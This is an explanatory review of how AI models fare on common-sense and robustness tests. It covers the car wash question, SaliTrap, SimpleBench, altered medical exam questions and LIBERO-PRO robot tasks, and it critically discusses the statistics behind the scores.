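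Early in 2026, Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put this question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models and tools for improving their answers. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 models chose correctly. These are the results of ten further attempts each:

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
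|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A perfect score here doesn't establish that a model is reliable, because a model that was right 90% of the time would get ten out of ten in about 35% of such tests (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Some of the models' reasoning was strange. On its first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It repeated this argument in all ten later attempts but concluded each time that the person should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the person might need to drive the car into the wash but still recommended walking, much as models in atomic chess rejected a move and then played it.

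Many people also got the question wrong. Wunderlich had a polling company put it to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Only seven of the models did better. The people chose between two buttons and, according to Wunderlich, had no time to think, so they might do better with more time. Their result also isn't quite comparable with GPT-5's seven out of ten, because GPT-5 changed its answer between attempts, while each person answered only once.

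### Knowing a fact and using it

The models almost certainly had the knowledge they needed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same question with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times under each of six conditions. With no added instructions, Claude was never right. Adding details about the user's car, such as its model and where it was parked, raised the score to 30%. Telling Claude to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85%. Setting out the task can't teach a model that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so Claude must have known this already.

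Jang and colleagues proposed a similar restatement for altered puzzles but reported no results, so Jo's experiment is some evidence that it can work. But the remedy seems fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when given the same instruction alone. When the instruction was placed inside two long prompts like those companies use in their products, the model gave 0 and 6 correct answers out of 20. With the better of these prompts, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of the seven recommended driving.

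*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models leaned towards walking before they could write any reasoning. It compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. For a car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. Even a score of 2.2 means the model gives "walk" about nine times the probability of "drive".

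The experiment then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. The scores followed the same S-shaped curve for both places, but the curve for the car wash was lower by between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. For example, if a model scored 9 for a coffee shop and the car wash lowered this by 4, the result would be 5, and the model would still say walk. If a model had recognised that the car must come too, its score for the car wash would have stayed about the same at every distance. These models instead treated the purpose of the trip as one more consideration to weigh against the distance.

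The seventh model, GPT-OSS 120B, favoured driving in all six wordings, but in Wunderlich's test it was right only once in ten attempts. The two tests used different distances, prompts and ways of reading the answer, so a model's result on this one question is a poor guide to its common sense.

The question is also no longer new, so later models may do better on it because they saw it in training. By September 2026, a joke website had included it in a quiz of well-known AI mistakes, according to ASCII's *あなたをAIに例えると「何億パラメータ」？*, a Japanese news report.

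### A thousand similar traps

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 such questions for a benchmark called SaliTrap. Each describes a plan that can't work and surrounds it with numbers that invite a calculation. In one, somebody wants to carry water with a slotted spoon. In others, they want to light a lighter 50 metres under water or fill up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A model passes if it points out the obstacle and doesn't go on to help with the plan. These are the results for five of the 12 models:

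| Model | Passed | Missed the obstacle | Noticed it but helped anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

Models that had noticed the obstacle but helped anyway could often state the relevant facts when the researchers asked about them without the surrounding task. This fits Jo's result. GLM-5.1 had less trouble noticing the obstacle than acting on it.

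Wu, Xue and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are, so the low scores don't mean that these models fail on half or more of everyday questions. The researchers had a strong reasoning model try each draft question, kept the questions it got wrong and rewrote the ones that were too easy for it. The marking is also strict. A model that explained why the spoon wouldn't work but still gave the requested number of trips could fail, although its answer would hardly mislead anyone.

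### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is an older and broader test of common sense, with 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that each question has six options and that a model's score is its average over five runs. According to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%.

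For a long time, no model came close. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing, so the wrong options must have misled it. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench ranking with 76.4%. Doroshenko reports that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%.

The best models may have caught up with the human average since then. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives scores from 8 September of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Tabbit, a browser company, took these figures from another source and marks them as unverified.

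It would be premature to say that models are now better than people at these questions. Each of the nine people answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the human average would be

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is only slightly larger than that. The test is also easier in one respect than a real conversation, because the prompt tells models to pick the most realistic answer. Somebody asking about a car wash wouldn't add that hint.

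### Easy questions in families of four

Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. It tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time, using 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

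The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. But on average they got only 85.8% of the families entirely right. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best figure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Most of this gap doesn't require any special weakness with altered questions. If a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four right

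0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

of the time. The exam therefore isn't evidence that small changes confuse the best models in the way that changed numbers confused older ones. It is better evidence that a small error rate adds up when somebody relies on many answers in a row. Among the remaining mistakes, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

These questions were also harder for models than randomly chosen ones would have been, because each family began with a question that at least one of five leading models had failed in May or June 2026. Models improve quickly on such questions, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months.

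A model that does well on one common-sense test may not do well on another task. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on common-sense benchmarks with their rankings on tasks such as interpreting sarcasm and indirect requests. On average, a model's rank changed by six places. Typically, about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task.

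All of these figures come from tests. Simple mistakes also happen in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues began by collecting social media posts about them. But people post surprising failures and not sensible answers, so the posts can't show how common the mistakes are. Estimating that would require a random sample of real conversations, with somebody checking the advice against facts the user hadn't mentioned.

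### "None of the other answers"

Language models do very well on medical examinations. For example, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical examination. The models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested whether such scores depend on familiar answers. The researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard collection of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In one question this replaced "Reassurance", so a model had to recognize that none of the other options was right. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed the new answer for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions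 of those 68 questions, prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These drops come from the counts of correct answers in the paper's table. The paper's text assigns the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently, apparently by mistake. The published margins of error are also doubtful. Their limits are all multiples of 1/74, as if the researchers had calculated them from 74 questions instead of 68.

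Bedi and colleagues reason that a model that truly works through the medicine should do equally well on both forms, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the task isn't quite the same, and the new wording would make it harder for people too. In the original form, a doctor who is unsure about some of the options can still choose the one that looks best. In the altered form, the doctor has to reject every remaining option. Suppose there are three, and the doctor correctly rejects each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. They would reject all three only

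0.9³ ≈ 73%

of the time. Many medical questions also ask for the best next step, and once the best option is gone, the second best may look acceptable. The study had no human comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the drop this extra difficulty explains.

This is unlikely to explain the whole drop in scores. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash got the same number of original questions right, yet Gemini lost nearly four times as many points on the changed ones. The two reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, perhaps because they checked each option more thoroughly. Some models may also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely the right answer in exams. Replacing a wrong option instead of the right one with that phrase would help test this, because a model that avoided the phrase would then do no worse than before.

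All six models date from early 2025 or before. Newer models scored highly on the Japanese examination, but its questions were unaltered, so those scores can't show whether the newer models would cope better with the change.

### From the examination to the consultation

Neither study tested one difference between examination questions and consultations. A question writer includes the symptoms and test results that matter, and usually lists the possible answers. Patients don't know which details matter, so a patient with a cough may not mention a new blood pressure tablet, even though some of these tablets cause coughing, and the doctor has to think to ask. The missing fact plays the same role as the car in the car wash question, except that the model can't supply it from general knowledge and has to ask the patient.

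A model could pass a medical exam and still give poor advice, either because it didn't ask the patient for enough information or because the patient misunderstood its answer. Researchers can measure this by presenting the same cases as written questions and as conversations with people who know only what a patient would know. If the model scored much lower in the conversations, the problem would be the conversation rather than the model's medical knowledge.

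Bedi and colleagues conclude that models should have only a supporting role, under human supervision, until they can cope with unfamiliar cases. That is sensible advice, but their evidence is a drop in scores on 68 examination questions. They didn't observe any patients or doctors using the models, so the study doesn't show how often the models make errors in actual care.

### Reaching for a bottle that isn't there

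A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and many succeed in more than 90% of attempts.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks in LIBERO are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. If the salad dressing is always in nearly the same place, a robot can succeed without looking for it. The model only has to recognise the scene and repeat the movements it learned there, moving the arm to the usual spot, closing the gripper, lifting, carrying and letting go. A model that located the bottle and planned a route to it would get the same score, so training doesn't reward the second method over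 the first, just as it didn't penalise the Pong programs for following the opponent's paddle.

LIBERO-PRO separates the two methods by changing the objects, their positions, the instructions, the task or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested three models, OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. Changes in position and task caused the largest drops, and in some conditions success fell from above 90% to zero. They also tried several more extreme changes:

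| Change | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Alphabet soup in place of the salad dressing | Picked up the soup |
| No salad dressing in the scene | Closed its gripper on empty air |
| A string of random letters as the instruction | Picked up the salad dressing as usual |
| Two familiar tasks in one instruction | Failed, though it could do each separately |

The first three results may stem from how the models were trained. They learned from demonstrations of successful tasks, which presumably never included a missing bottle or a meaningless instruction, so a model might detect that something was wrong without having learned to stop. Moving the bottle is a fairer test because the instruction still makes sense and the arm only has to reach slightly differently. OpenVLA and pi0 failed every time the object was moved by more than 0.2 simulator distance units. Even with smaller shifts, the arm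 tended to go to the old location.

The models often coped better when the researchers changed an object's colour or rephrased the instruction. Zhou and colleagues argue that this robustness is mostly an illusion, because a robot that ignores the instruction won't be affected by new wording. Their argument is convincing for the robot that still did its task when the instruction was random letters, but it is harder to reconcile with their introduction, which describes the models as severely sensitive to rephrasing. The effect probably differs between models and tasks.

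### More varied training for robots

The strongest of the three models, pi0.5, still had some success when objects were moved by up to about 0.4 units. It completed 38% of attempts in one group of tasks with changed positions, where OpenVLA and pi0 completed none. Zhou and colleagues attribute its advantage to a larger design and more diverse training data. The data explanation would fit the finding that game programs benefit from training on varied levels, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the design. To do that, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with objects in fixed places and once with the places varied.

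Even pi0.5 failed in most of those attempts, so the variety in its training was not enough. It may also have been the wrong kind of variety, as in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels.

LIBERO-PRO's results are from 2025 and cover only three models. Other researchers have since built similar tests. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) cites several of them, including LIBERO-Plus, which increases the changes gradually, and LIBERO-Para, which focuses on rephrased instructions. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each model's score under changed conditions with its score on the original tasks.

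All of these LIBERO tests are simulated. The failures could well be worse in a real kitchen, which can have clutter, poor light and people who put things back in the wrong place. But a factory can keep every object in its expected position, and a replayed movement may work well there.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that robots in use struggle in unstructured environments, meaning places that nobody has arranged to suit them. Self-driving cars are a notable exception, having reached large-scale use with promising early safety records. But driving is a different task from handling objects, so those records can't show how often a robot arm would fail in a home.
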